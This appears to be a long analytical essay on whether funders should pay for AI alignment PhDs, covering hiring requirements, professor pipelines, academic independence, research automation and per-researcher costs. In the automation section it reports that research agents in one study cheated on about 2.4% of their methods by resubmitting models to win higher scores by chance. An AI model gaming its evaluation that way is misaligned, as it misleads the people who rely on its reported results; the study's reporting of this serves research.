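Google DeepMind's requirements rise with seniority. Its adverts *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) and *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026) require only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The scientist role is more surprising, because commenters on Gleave's essay remembered DeepMind requiring doctorates for research scientists. DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026) requires a PhD or equivalent experience, plus six years' work in machine learning and at least one publication. An undated DeepMind advert for an alignment scientist also requires a "PhD or equivalent".

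The most telling non-profit advert is *Research Lead* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research institute that Gleave co-founded. The role is the one he thinks a PhD prepares people for, but FAR.AI doesn't require a PhD. It wants a strong research record in a highly technical subject, a view about which safety research matters most, and experience of leading a team or mentoring. The selection process takes applicants about 50 hours, including a five-day paid work trial. METR uses some mix of coding tests, take-home tasks, interviews and a trial of about two days.

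These trials help explain why the degree matters so little. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that organisations rely on credentials when they can't judge technical ability themselves. A team of researchers can probably learn more from watching a candidate work for a week than from a certificate.

The same post expected government agencies to care much more about credentials than start-ups do, but the main AI institutes don't. The British government's AI Security Institute names no degree in its advert for *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. It wants publicly visible work, which can include blog posts, and it counts training at MATS or a similar programme as a useful signal. Its advert for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* doesn't name a degree either, even though the job needs expertise in both machine learning and computational biology.

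CAISI, the American counterpart, goes further. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which advertised for a scientist in NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026). The rules state that "Education cannot be used to qualify for this position." NIST instead requires a year of specialised experience, including authorship of peer-reviewed research. (For a different CAISI job, writing technical guidelines, NIST does ask for a bachelor's degree.)

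The European Union expects to hire about 40 people on contract in 2027 to help enforce its AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The call is open to specialists in alignment and interpretability and lists no degree for them, though it requires lawyers to have law degrees. General EU rules for contract staff at that grade normally require a university degree, but not a doctorate. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wants a PhD or equivalent experience for one research post.

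Job adverts list only minimum requirements, and Gleave and colleagues point out that most research leads at the big companies seem to have PhDs anyway. "Equivalent experience" can also be hard to get. Almost every new PhD meets NIST's requirement of peer-reviewed papers, while many good engineers don't. But a fellow who publishes a paper or two has a similar record after a year, so, judging by the adverts, employers support short fellowships as well as PhDs.

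A doctorate still helps in ways that job adverts don't mention. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* concedes that the degree adds credibility in AI governance and helps people rise in some organisations. A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* called higher education in the US one of the easiest ways for foreigners to get long-term permission to work there. Anthropic sponsors visas, but warns that it can't do so for every role or candidate. Some foreign researchers might therefore be able to join an American safety team only by first studying at an American university, and a funder that stopped supporting PhDs would lose them.

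### What a professor adds

Universities are the exception. Baylor University's *Assistant/Associate Professor* advertises two AI posts starting in August 2027 and requires a PhD in computer science or a closely related field. Colorado State University's *Assistant Professor of Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence* has the same requirement. For a data science professorship, UC San Diego also accepts an equivalent degree or advancement to candidacy, which means the applicant has passed their exams but not finished the thesis. Even ten years as an excellent engineer at Anthropic would not replace these qualifications at any of the three.

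The number of PhDs trained affects field capacity, the number of people able to lead, supervise and teach alignment research over the long run. Only universities award doctorates, and professors do most of the supervising. Colorado State expects its new professor to spend 55% of the job on research, 35% on teaching and 10% on service, such as committee work. Students also learn from each other, so a professor can train more people than her own hours would allow.

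A professor also costs the field little, because the university pays her. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* observes that an alignment student may take a place that would otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, while a job at a safety organisation would have gone to another safety researcher anyway. The argument is stronger for professors. Baylor will fill its two posts whether or not an alignment researcher applies, and will pay both salaries, perhaps for thirty years. If one post goes to an alignment researcher, the field gains a supervisor at almost no cost to its own funders.

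The 10% of a professor's job spent on service may matter more than its share suggests, because it includes choosing new colleagues and deciding what the words in a job advert mean. Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* lists "AI Safety & Trustworthiness" as an area of interest and gives adversarial AI, platform integrity, bot detection and secure systems as examples. Someone who studies how social networks catch fake accounts would easily fit that description, but someone who studies whether models deceive their developers might have to persuade the committee. That would be easier if one member already worked on the subject.

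Grant panels work in a similar way. Now that the National Science Foundation funds a smaller share of proposals, one informed panellist could determine whether a good alignment proposal gets funded. But the others can outvote that panellist, and nobody seems to have measured how often one panellist changes the outcome.

### One new professor, year by year

The main problem is how long all this takes. Suppose a student applies in December 2026 and everything goes well:

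- **Autumn 2027:** She starts the PhD.
- **Autumn 2031:** She applies for professorships while finishing her thesis. Universities recruit about a year ahead. In UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026), for example, the university opened applications on 4 September and will give full consideration to those that arrive by 1 December.
- **August 2032:** She starts work as an assistant professor.
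- **December 2032:** The first students apply to work with her.
- **Autumn 2033:** Two of them start. She takes one more every year after that.
- **Summer 2038:** The first two graduate.

Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 and becomes a professor straight after it would have six students and no graduates by the end of 2037. Nine of her students would have graduated by 2045 if none dropped out. If she and her students each took the American median of 5.7 years, the first would graduate in about 2040. Many people also work as a post-doc before they become a professor, and two years of that would delay the first graduates to about 2042.

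The students do useful work before they graduate, so the field gains something from about 2034. But the first two won't be ready to lead their own research until nearly twelve years after our student applied. The table shows the chance that transformative AI arrives before then, again assuming it has the same chance of arriving each year.

| Median arrival of transformative AI | Chance it has not arrived by summer 2038 | Expected number of the nine who graduate before it arrives |
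|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 4% | 0.2 |
| 5 years | 20% | 1.3 |
| 10 years | 45% | 3.3 |
| 25 years | 73% | 6.0 |

Shortening the median timeline from 25 years to five cuts the number of useful graduates by almost four-fifths, but it raises the break-even multiplier for the student's own career only from 1.15 to 2 (with v = 0). A funder can therefore think a student is worth funding for her own work and still put very little weight on the students she might one day supervise.

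The table also assumes that she becomes a professor, and most students won't. If one funded student in ten does (an invented figure), each PhD grant leads to about 0.3 extra doctorates by 2045 if the median timeline is ten years, and about 0.13 if it is five. The five-year figure is too small to affect the funding decision. Ord's case for slow investments such as training students is much stronger with his own median of 2038.

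Our professor would bring people into the field sooner by teaching than by supervising PhDs. She gives her first course in the 2032–33 academic year. If she teaches 60 students a year and one of them goes into alignment who otherwise wouldn't have (these numbers are also invented), her teaching will have added 13 people by 2045, compared with nine from her research group. The first could have a job in 2033, five years before anyone graduates from the group. The students she brings in this way would have much less training than a new PhD, but judging by the adverts above, several employers would consider them after a few years' experience or a good fellowship.

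Research leads outside universities can build teams sooner. FAR.AI started in July 2022 and grew to more than 40 staff by April 2026, in less time than a computer science PhD usually takes. Its research leads mentor junior staff, and it tells applicants that they can direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers. But this comparison overstates the non-profit's advantage, because not all of its staff do research, and some of them presumably learned how at a university. It also has to keep raising money to pay them, while a professor's job doesn't disappear when a foundation changes its priorities.

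### Supervisors who leave

Most new PhDs go to industry, according to CRA's figures. The rest include people who go into government or non-profits, and post-docs who may later leave academia. The one-in-ten figure for new PhDs who become professors is therefore a guess, but not an especially pessimistic one.

Pay has the same effect. OpenAI offers alignment researchers $295,000 to $500,000 a year, before equity, and Anthropic offers $350,000 to $500,000. NIST offered $121,785 to $197,200 for its research scientist, and most offers at the AI Security Institute are between £65,000 and £145,000. Assistant professors' salaries are usually much closer to the government figures than to the companies'.

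The CRA figure covers new graduates, so it can't show how many established professors leave. Almost the only evidence on that is a complaint from one of Gleave's commenters that willing supervisors are leaving. It's one person's impression, but a serious worry because there are so few such supervisors to begin with. When a commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* asked where to study, the reply was a short list of strong places: Berkeley, which has historically had the most people thinking about existential risk from AI, Toronto, and the Boston universities. Another commenter recommended Arkose's database of professors with open positions. If two or three well-known supervisors leave, many applicants lose their best option.

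On any timeline short enough to worry about, keeping an existing professor does more for the field's capacity than training a new student to become one. A professor with a full research group who takes one student a year also graduates about one a year. If she leaves in 2027, the field could lose up to ten graduates between 2028 and 2037, all before a new PhD student who becomes a professor would graduate any students. Her students closest to finishing may find another supervisor, so the loss is perhaps six.

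When a professor leaves for a company, the university loses more than the field does. She may do better safety research at the company than she could have done with four GPUs at the university, and she can still mentor fellows in the evenings. Some people also come back or never fully leave. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* lists Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. Professors could do Anthropic's new residency during a sabbatical, though it's too early to say how many will return to their universities.

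Someone who finishes a PhD next year can help much sooner than someone who starts one. If a 2027 graduate takes the Baylor job in August, her first students can start in autumn 2028 and finish in 2033, five years earlier than in the example above. If the median forecast for transformative AI is five years away, the chance that it hasn't arrived by the time they finish is 41%, compared with 20% in that example. A foundation that mainly wants more professors should first try to persuade alignment students who are about to graduate to apply for these jobs. It can only do that if somebody funded PhDs five years ago, which is the best argument for continuing to fund some now.

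### Independence from AI companies

Universities may also be worth supporting because they aren't AI companies. A professor can publish a paper showing that a company's safety method doesn't work, and the company can't sack her or stop publication. She can also spend ten years on a subject that no company finds useful.

Companies' job adverts support part of this argument. Anthropic tells alignment applicants that it works as one team on a few large research efforts and values impact over work on "smaller and more specific puzzles". That may be sensible for a company, but it leaves those puzzles to others, and a few may turn out to be important. The shortage of company papers on misinformation also suggests that companies leave gaps.

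But companies do criticize their own products a fair amount. OpenAI's misalignment team builds demonstrations of how AI systems can go wrong, and stress-tests the company's safety measures until they fail. In the job advert, OpenAI says it wants its researchers to write influential papers, "internal or external". If the paper is internal, a damning flaw may be fixed quickly without anyone outside the company hearing about it. A professor would normally publish the flaw, but she probably couldn't have found it without access to the company's models.

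Professors aren't the only researchers outside the AI companies. FAR.AI promises not to censor its researchers, asking only that they protect confidential information and make clear when they are speaking for themselves. The AI Security Institute offers "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure" and opportunities to publish. Its staff get early access to several companies' unreleased models, compare the models' hidden reasoning, and review the companies' safety arguments before release. This is far better for checking a company's claims than anything a university can offer. None of these jobs requires a PhD.

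Each of these outsiders depends on somebody, though. FAR.AI tests models before release for OpenAI and other developers, and could lose that work if it annoyed them. Government researchers answer to governments, and some have little job security. The European Commission's contracts start at one year and can't exceed six in total. NIST warns that new staff may face a year's trial, after which their employment ends unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. Only the university adverts here offer tenure, a permanent post from which it is very hard to dismiss someone.

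Academics depend on companies too. Some rely on them for money or model credits, often with no stated end date, and Karvonen and colleagues needed Anthropic staff to test their method on a closed model. A professor who needs this kind of help has a reason not to criticise the company providing it. Her students have a reason too, since most of them will probably work in industry and might interview at a company they criticised earlier in their PhD.

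These are reasons to expect some caution, but they don't show that any academic has held back a result. The pressure also varies a lot by subject. A mathematician studying idealised agents needs nothing from a company. Someone doing interpretability on open-weight models needs a company to have released the weights, but can keep using a downloaded copy whatever she publishes. Academics are least independent when they study the strongest closed models, where outside criticism would be most useful, because the company decides who gets access and for how long.

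Academic freedom is only useful if academics use it. Professors without tenure need papers and grants, which push them towards fashionable topics. In the US, the tenure decision usually comes after about six years, so a student who starts a PhD in 2027 would face it around 2038, at about the time her first students graduate. A foundation that wants independent criticism of AI companies before 2030 will have to get it from people who already have secure jobs, probably by paying for a post-doc or an engineer to work with a tenured professor interested in alignment.

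## What is five years of research training worth if AI takes over research tasks?

AI could make a PhD less useful years before transformative AI arrives, by taking over the work that students spend the degree learning to do. By the time a student graduates in 2032, AI systems may already write the code, run the experiments and draft the papers, and few employers may still pay people for that work. The break-even formula leaves this out because m, the graduate's advantage over the same person without a PhD, is held constant.

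It's easy to count the effect of research automation twice. AI that replaces most human research labour is transformative AI by definition, so S, the chance that it hasn't arrived by graduation, already covers that scenario. The formula misses only the period when AI does part of a researcher's work. Because m compares the graduate with someone who has spent five years in a job, partial automation changes m only if it hurts one of them more than the other. If AI takes over engineering first, the graduate could even gain relative to the worker.

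### Execution and judgement

Execution means writing code, building datasets, running experiments and writing up results. Judgement means choosing a problem worth working on, then deciding whether a result is true and important, and what to try next. Research contributors mostly need to be good at execution, while research leads also need judgement. Doctoral students usually start with execution.

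AI can already do one traditional beginner's exercise, which is reproducing a published study's results using the original code and data. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of this task, in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. Google DeepMind's safety team has a rough hiring test of whether an applicant can reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours. That is harder if the applicant has to write the code from scratch, but it tests a similar skill, which is becoming easier to get from AI.

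### What the companies measured on themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps) were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers agents could replace. OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

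OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence that humans still do the planning than it sounds, because OpenAI counted tokens (fragments of text), so a one-line decision to abandon a project counts for far less than the project's thousands of lines of code.

Anthropic rates its own research on a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, its model Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI does large chunks under close direction. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Full autonomy would include identifying the problem in the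 first place, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

Outsiders can't check these numbers. Both companies chose what to count, and both sell the systems they were rating. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic worked from Slack messages and other internal records. Staff surveys aren't much better. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

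AI also seems to speed up research overall by less than the shares suggest. In the month that Claude led 26% of the work, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). OpenAI offers the plausible explanation that as AI speeds up other tasks, the ones it does worst take up more of researchers' time.

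OpenAI's next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 would be in her first year in March 2028.

### One model, two kinds of research

Two studies from summer 2026 tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research tasks and got nearly opposite results.

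In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw its score on several benchmarks and tried again. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

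For comparison, 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, about as much as a student halfway through an alignment PhD. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers covered, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

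The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck, while the researchers had one attempt and never saw a result. A real student would have spent months revising. But another finding is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's choice of direction added nothing measurable in this kind of work.

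In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 in credits and time on GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would any conference submission, and gave it scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

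The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own GPU set-ups, although nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the researchers' own early ideas. But the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests that were too small to be conclusive. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts for many of the reasons that the human reviewers later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures.

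Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI is about to improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Still, the scores weren't close to borderline.

The main difference between the two studies is that Chen's agents had a score to improve, while Kirgis's agents had to decide whether they had answered the question. Somebody had already made the most important judgements in Chen's study by choosing the problems and benchmarks. That probably makes developing new training methods on small models less valuable for a student than the earlier v of about a half suggests, and building good benchmarks more valuable.

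### Does judgement become more valuable?

When AI makes research tasks easy to carry out, good direction becomes the main constraint, so a degree that teaches people to direct research should be worth more. Kirgis's results support this, as does Anthropic's willingness to pay senior people from other fields for their judgement about problems.

Alignment may need human judgement for longer than other research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated research could therefore contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, and a company could become wrongly confident that it had aligned a system. This is a reason to train more people who can find such errors. But experts may miss them too, so the argument supports funding PhDs only if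 a PhD makes people better at finding them, and nobody has shown that.

Chen's 60 runs suggest the opposite, at least for problems with good benchmarks. There will probably be more such problems, because building a benchmark for a fuzzy problem lets agents take over part of it.

### Learning to judge without doing the work

If Gleave is right that research taste comes from testing ideas, students learn much of it while fixing code or trying to understand a strange graph. If agents do this work, a student may graduate with good papers without having learned to judge experiments.

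The TabPFN experiment on detecting changes in data shows how this could go wrong. The agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours, and then argued that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". He could see the mistake because he had spent months on the question. A first-year student who had handed the whole project to an agent might have believed its argument and dismissed a promising idea.

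AI could also improve the training. If agents cut the time to test an idea from six months to two, a student gets three times as many chances to learn what works. Sohl-Dickstein expects a widening gap between students who use AI to cheat on homework and students who use it as a personal tutor. He also says that getting good work from a language model takes much the same skill as getting it from graduate students, namely setting clear tasks of the right size. If he's right, a student who directs agents is practising part of a research lead's job from the first year.

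There is little direct evidence. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They used Claude for about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and some worried about losing skills (*Anthropic Publishes Internal Research*, 2025). But these people already had the skills, and their worries don't show that those skills declined. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen this year at several teams' office hours for helping researchers fix experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This saves time, but a beginner might have learned a lot from watching an experienced colleague find the fault.

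A supervisor can protect the training by having students do their first project or two mostly by hand. That would lower v, because students would produce less in those years, but it would raise m if the theory about learning is right. Nobody seems to have compared students trained with and without agents, so it's hard to say how much hand work is enough.

### Should students avoid long projects?

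Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher known for originating diffusion models (the technique behind many image generators), gave a talk to scientists at MIT called *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (2025). He expected AI to be capable of scientists' intellectual work within about two to five years. He told his audience to ask whether a project would still matter when they finished it, instead of whether it would matter today. Above all, he wanted them to avoid spending two hard years on something they could have done in three days by waiting two years to start.

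He drew several conclusions:

- Work on targeted projects in fairly large collaborations, so that you finish before AI catches up. He found it "horrifying" that this discourages open-ended exploration, but thought it was probably true.
- Avoid problems that bigger models will solve anyway, and choose work that becomes more useful as models improve, such as building datasets or setting the questions that later research will ask.
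- Prefer projects that show early whether the idea is any good.
- Be suspicious if everyone likes your idea, because ten other people are probably working on it. Choose something weirder.

The last point is in tension with the first, because large collaborations rarely form around ideas that most people find strange. A junior member also gets little practice at choosing problems, and a student needs a thesis of her own. She could reasonably join a large project in her first two years to make faster progress and save the strange idea for later, though by his reasoning that is when AI is most likely to do it first.

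In his example of the three-day project, waiting doesn't produce the result sooner if the student can switch to better tools as they appear. Suppose a project would take 24 months at today's pace, and AI doubles the pace every year (an invented rate). A student who starts now finishes in about 15 months. A student who waits a year finishes in month 21, after nine months of work. Waiting saves her six months of work but delays the result by six months, so it makes sense only if she has something better to do in the meantime. In alignment, the delay itself could be harmful.

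Most of Sohl-Dickstein's advice is about choosing projects, and he wasn't telling people to avoid PhDs. A PhD usually consists of several projects, so a student can follow his advice by planning papers that take six months instead of three years. His story about a graduate student is more worrying for a funder. The student expected AGI in about three years, but planned to finish the PhD, do a post-doc and look for a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein thought the student's plans should match their beliefs.

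His timetable has held up so far and may have been too slow. Extrapolating METR's trend, he expected AI to manage a full day's work half the time by early 2027. By June 2026, METR had estimated that one of Anthropic's models could work for at least 16 hours, according to *When AI builds itself*.

### Can one student do the work of a group?

Agents can already do much of the execution that used to take a research group. At Chen's prices, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the GPUs. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which people still choose the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. A student with a few thousand dollars and four GPUs could have a small version of that now.

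But a group also checks its members' work, and a student with agents has to do most of the checking herself. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Agents' ideas also vary less than colleagues' do. On the power-seeking problem, 95% of the methods that Chen's agents proposed came from a single family of techniques. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, which a busy student could easily miss.

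Employees at AI companies benefit more from agents than students do. The median researcher at OpenAI uses over $600 of AI computing a day at public prices, or roughly $150,000 over a working year, several times a typical doctoral stipend. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited what its publicly available Fable 5 model can do in frontier AI research, so students may not be able to buy the best AI research assistants at any price. Agents therefore make a student more productive but probably lower her v relative to a job at a company, while her v relative to independent research might not change much.

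### What to expect by 2032

The evidence favours the view that judgement will become more valuable. AI agents in 2026 did well when someone had defined success and badly otherwise, and companies say they haven't reached full autonomy, even though they would like to report it. On this view, a PhD most benefits students who would otherwise become research engineers, because five years of engineering would train them in what AI does best.

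This conclusion is fairly safe for roughly the first two years of a PhD that starts in 2027, but only slightly more likely than not to hold in 2032. Kirgis tested two research questions, and Anthropic already has stronger models than those tested. The share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Sohl-Dickstein thinks demand for the best people will soar for a while and then fall to almost nothing. If he is right, human judgement could be most valuable while the student is still developing it, and someone who took a job in 2027 would be better placed to benefit.

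The formula's result depends heavily on whether judgement is still scarce at graduation and the PhD taught it. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, suppose m is 2 when both are true and 0.8 otherwise (I invented both values). At even odds, m averages 1.4, which is enough on a ten-year median timeline but just short of the 1.5 needed on a five-year one, with v = 0.5. At 60%, m averages 1.52, which just clears the five-year threshold.

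Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Someone who applies for a PhD this December may see the results before starting. If the original authors begin accepting the agents' papers, the case for spending five years learning to judge research will be much weaker.

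## What does a funder's money buy, and can a grant allow for early exit?

An applicant admitted to MIT's PhD program in electrical engineering and computer science doesn't need a foundation's money to attend. According to MIT EECS's *Funding Your Graduate PhD Degree* (2023), the department funds its students for the whole degree as long as they make good progress. In 2023–24 a student with an outside fellowship got $4,593 a month, $200 more than a student on a research assistantship. A foundation that paid for such a student would have raised her income by $200 a month and left the department with a stipend for someone else.

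At a university like this, any difference a grant makes has to come from something other than enrolment. The grant may change the student's topic, her supervisor or the time she spends teaching, but there is less evidence for some of these effects than for others.

### What changes because of the grant

Almost no doctoral students in MIT's computing college pay for their own degrees. MIT's *Graduate Tuition & Aid* reports that in 2024–25, 40% of them held research assistantships, 40% had fellowships and 18% were teaching assistants. The remaining 2% supported themselves or had other funding.

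A grant is more likely to add a student where places depend on money. In Britain, UKRI limits the share of studentships that can go to international students (UKRI, *Guidance for training grant holders*), so a supervisor may want a foreign applicant but have no money to pay her. Some British programmes also accept spring applications from people who bring their own funding, according to a comment on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*. In the US, the National Science Foundation (NSF) gives its graduate fellowships only to citizens, nationals and permanent residents. It expects to make about 1,500 awards in the round that closed in October 2026. It made 2,500 awards from nearly 14,000 applicants in the previous round, according to EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation's *NSF announces 2026 Graduate Research Fellowship Program awards*.

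When the NSF awards fewer fellowships, departments usually find another way to pay the PhD students they have already admitted, but they may then admit fewer. MIT's *AY2027 Stipend Levels* mentions a significant reduction in federal research funding and a higher tax on the university's endowment. Private money probably adds more places now than it did in 2023, though MIT doesn't say how many places it has cut.

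A funder can change a student's topic more easily than her decision to enrol, because a student with her own money isn't tied to the professor's grant. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, tries to pay only for changes of topic. Its PhD fellowship accepts existing students who "would not otherwise have funding" for research on existential risk from AI, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. The condition is sensible but hard to enforce, because applicants have a reason to overstate their need. A funder could separately ask the supervisor what the student will work on if the application fails.

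The evidence on how funding affects a student's choice of supervisor consists mostly of rules. According to Emory University's *PhD Funding Rates for Faculty Sponsors by Academic Year*, a professor who pays a student from a research grant owes the university $12,479 in tuition for 2026–27, on top of the stipend. The professor owes no tuition if the student holds an NSF fellowship. A student with her own money can therefore approach professors who have time but no grants. NSF also lets fellows move to another university after the first year, which helps if a supervisor turns out badly or leaves for a company. These rules don't show how often students end up with a better supervisor as a result.

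Freedom from teaching is the least valuable thing a grant buys. Suppose a teaching assistant works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks a year (invented figures). A grant that spares her two years of teaching gives her about 22 extra full-time weeks for research. She may want to do some teaching anyway if she hopes to become a professor, and NSF fellows can also teach, according to UIC's *NSF Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)*.

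The price of each additional alignment PhD depends on what the students would have done without a grant. Suppose a foundation makes ten grants of $250,000. Without the money, one student wouldn't have enrolled, three would have enrolled but worked on something else, and six would have done the same alignment research. The foundation has paid $2.5 million for four additional alignment PhDs, or $625,000 each, plus some comfort and independence for the other six.

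### What a researcher-year costs

The cost of funding a PhD student in the United States varies by more than a factor of two. A doctoral student in engineering at the University of Alabama at Birmingham costs at least $50,588 a year including tuition, or $253,000 over five years, according to the UAB School of Engineering's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026). MIT pays doctoral fellows $52,764 for 2026–27, and adding tuition and health insurance at 2023–24 prices brings the total to about $116,000 a year, or $579,000 over five years.

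A funder may not have to pay full tuition. NSF gives the university $16,000 a year for each fellow, and the university has to cover the rest. A small foundation has less bargaining power but can still ask for the same terms. Outside funders seem to pay a lot. The MIT Graduate Student Union claims in *MIT can afford to give grad workers a living wage* that MIT collected $59.3 million in tuition from graduate workers on external fellowships, although the union used the figure to argue for higher pay.

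British doctorates are shorter and cheaper. UKRI's minimum for 2026–27 is a £21,805 stipend and a £5,238 fee, and University of Glasgow's *UKRI Fee and Stipend Levels* gives unconfirmed rates up to 2031–32. At those rates, three and a half years from autumn 2027 would cost about £101,000, or $134,000 at $1.33 to the pound. Universities usually charge international students much higher fees, so the cheapest students to fund in Britain are often those UKRI would also fund.

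Fellowships are harder to price. Kidd, who co-leads MATS, wrote while raising money for its 2026 programmes that each additional fellow cost $40,800. For the winter 2027 programme, MATS offers $6,400 a month, computing worth up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, and housing and meals. A fellow who used the whole computing budget would cost about $62,000 over 12 weeks before housing and meals, so Kidd must have assumed that fellows would use much less computing or that the budget was smaller. Anthropic's programme costs more. The company Granted, which blogs about research funding, puts computing at roughly $60,000 per fellow and the total at probably over $75,000. But the stipend is $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months, so the total is nearer $125,000.

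Independent research has no standard price. Paying somebody the MATS stipend for a whole year would cost $77,000, excluding computing. A junior salary at the AI Security Institute, taken as the lower end of its usual range, is £65,000, or about $108,000 with an assumed 25% for employer costs. A postdoc at Birmingham costs at least $71,233.

The table shows what $3 million buys under each option, assuming that everyone starts in autumn 2027 and that prices stay flat except for the British PhD. It counts only the years that the budget pays for.

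| Option | Unit price | Researcher-years before 2030 | Cost of each | Researcher-years before 2035 | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American PhD, Birmingham prices | $253,000 | 28 | $108,000 | 59 | $51,000 |
| American PhD, full MIT price | $579,000 | 12 | $248,000 | 26 | $116,000 |
| British PhD, three and a half years | $134,000 | 50 | $60,000 | 78 | $38,000 |
| MATS place, 12 weeks | $41,000 | 17 | $177,000 | 17 | $177,000 |
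| Postdoc, per year | $71,000 | 42 | $71,000 | 42 | $71,000 |
| Independent researcher, per year | $77,000 | 39 | $77,000 | 39 | $77,000 |
| Junior researcher, per year | $108,000 | 28 | $108,000 | 28 | $108,000 |

Per year of research before 2030, a doctoral student at Birmingham costs the foundation as much as a junior employee, even though the student earns far less, because the foundation has also promised money for 2030, 2031 and most of 2032. If it could stop paying at the end of 2029, the cost per researcher-year would fall by $57,000, to $51,000. A funder with short timelines should try hard to avoid that extra cost.

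A student's year is also worth less than an employee's. If it is worth half as much (v = 0.5), the Birmingham student costs $102,000 per equivalent employee year, counting everything before 2035. That is almost the same as the junior researcher, before giving the PhD any credit for training. The British student costs $77,000. But these figures assume that the research would not have happened without the grant, and doctoral years are the ones another funder was most likely to cover. If half the British students would have done the same research anyway, their cost rises to $154,000.

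The fellowship looks like very poor value because it mostly funds recruitment and training, while others pay for the work fellows do afterwards. Suppose one in five MATS fellows would otherwise never have worked in the field, and those people stay in it from January 2028. The $3 million then yields about 46 researcher-years before 2030 and 120 before 2035, at $65,000 and $25,000 per researcher-year. If the share is one in twenty, the costs are $123,000 and $70,000. The same one-in-five assumption adds only about six researcher-years to the American PhDs before 2035, because students who start in 2027 graduate so late.

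Almost everything depends on that share, and the best-known data can't be used to calculate it. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people in 2023 who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by one of its grantmakers, reports that 60% of them named a programme her team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. That figure is impressive, but the survey covered few of the people the programmes failed to influence. A respondent might also have entered the field a year later without the programme.

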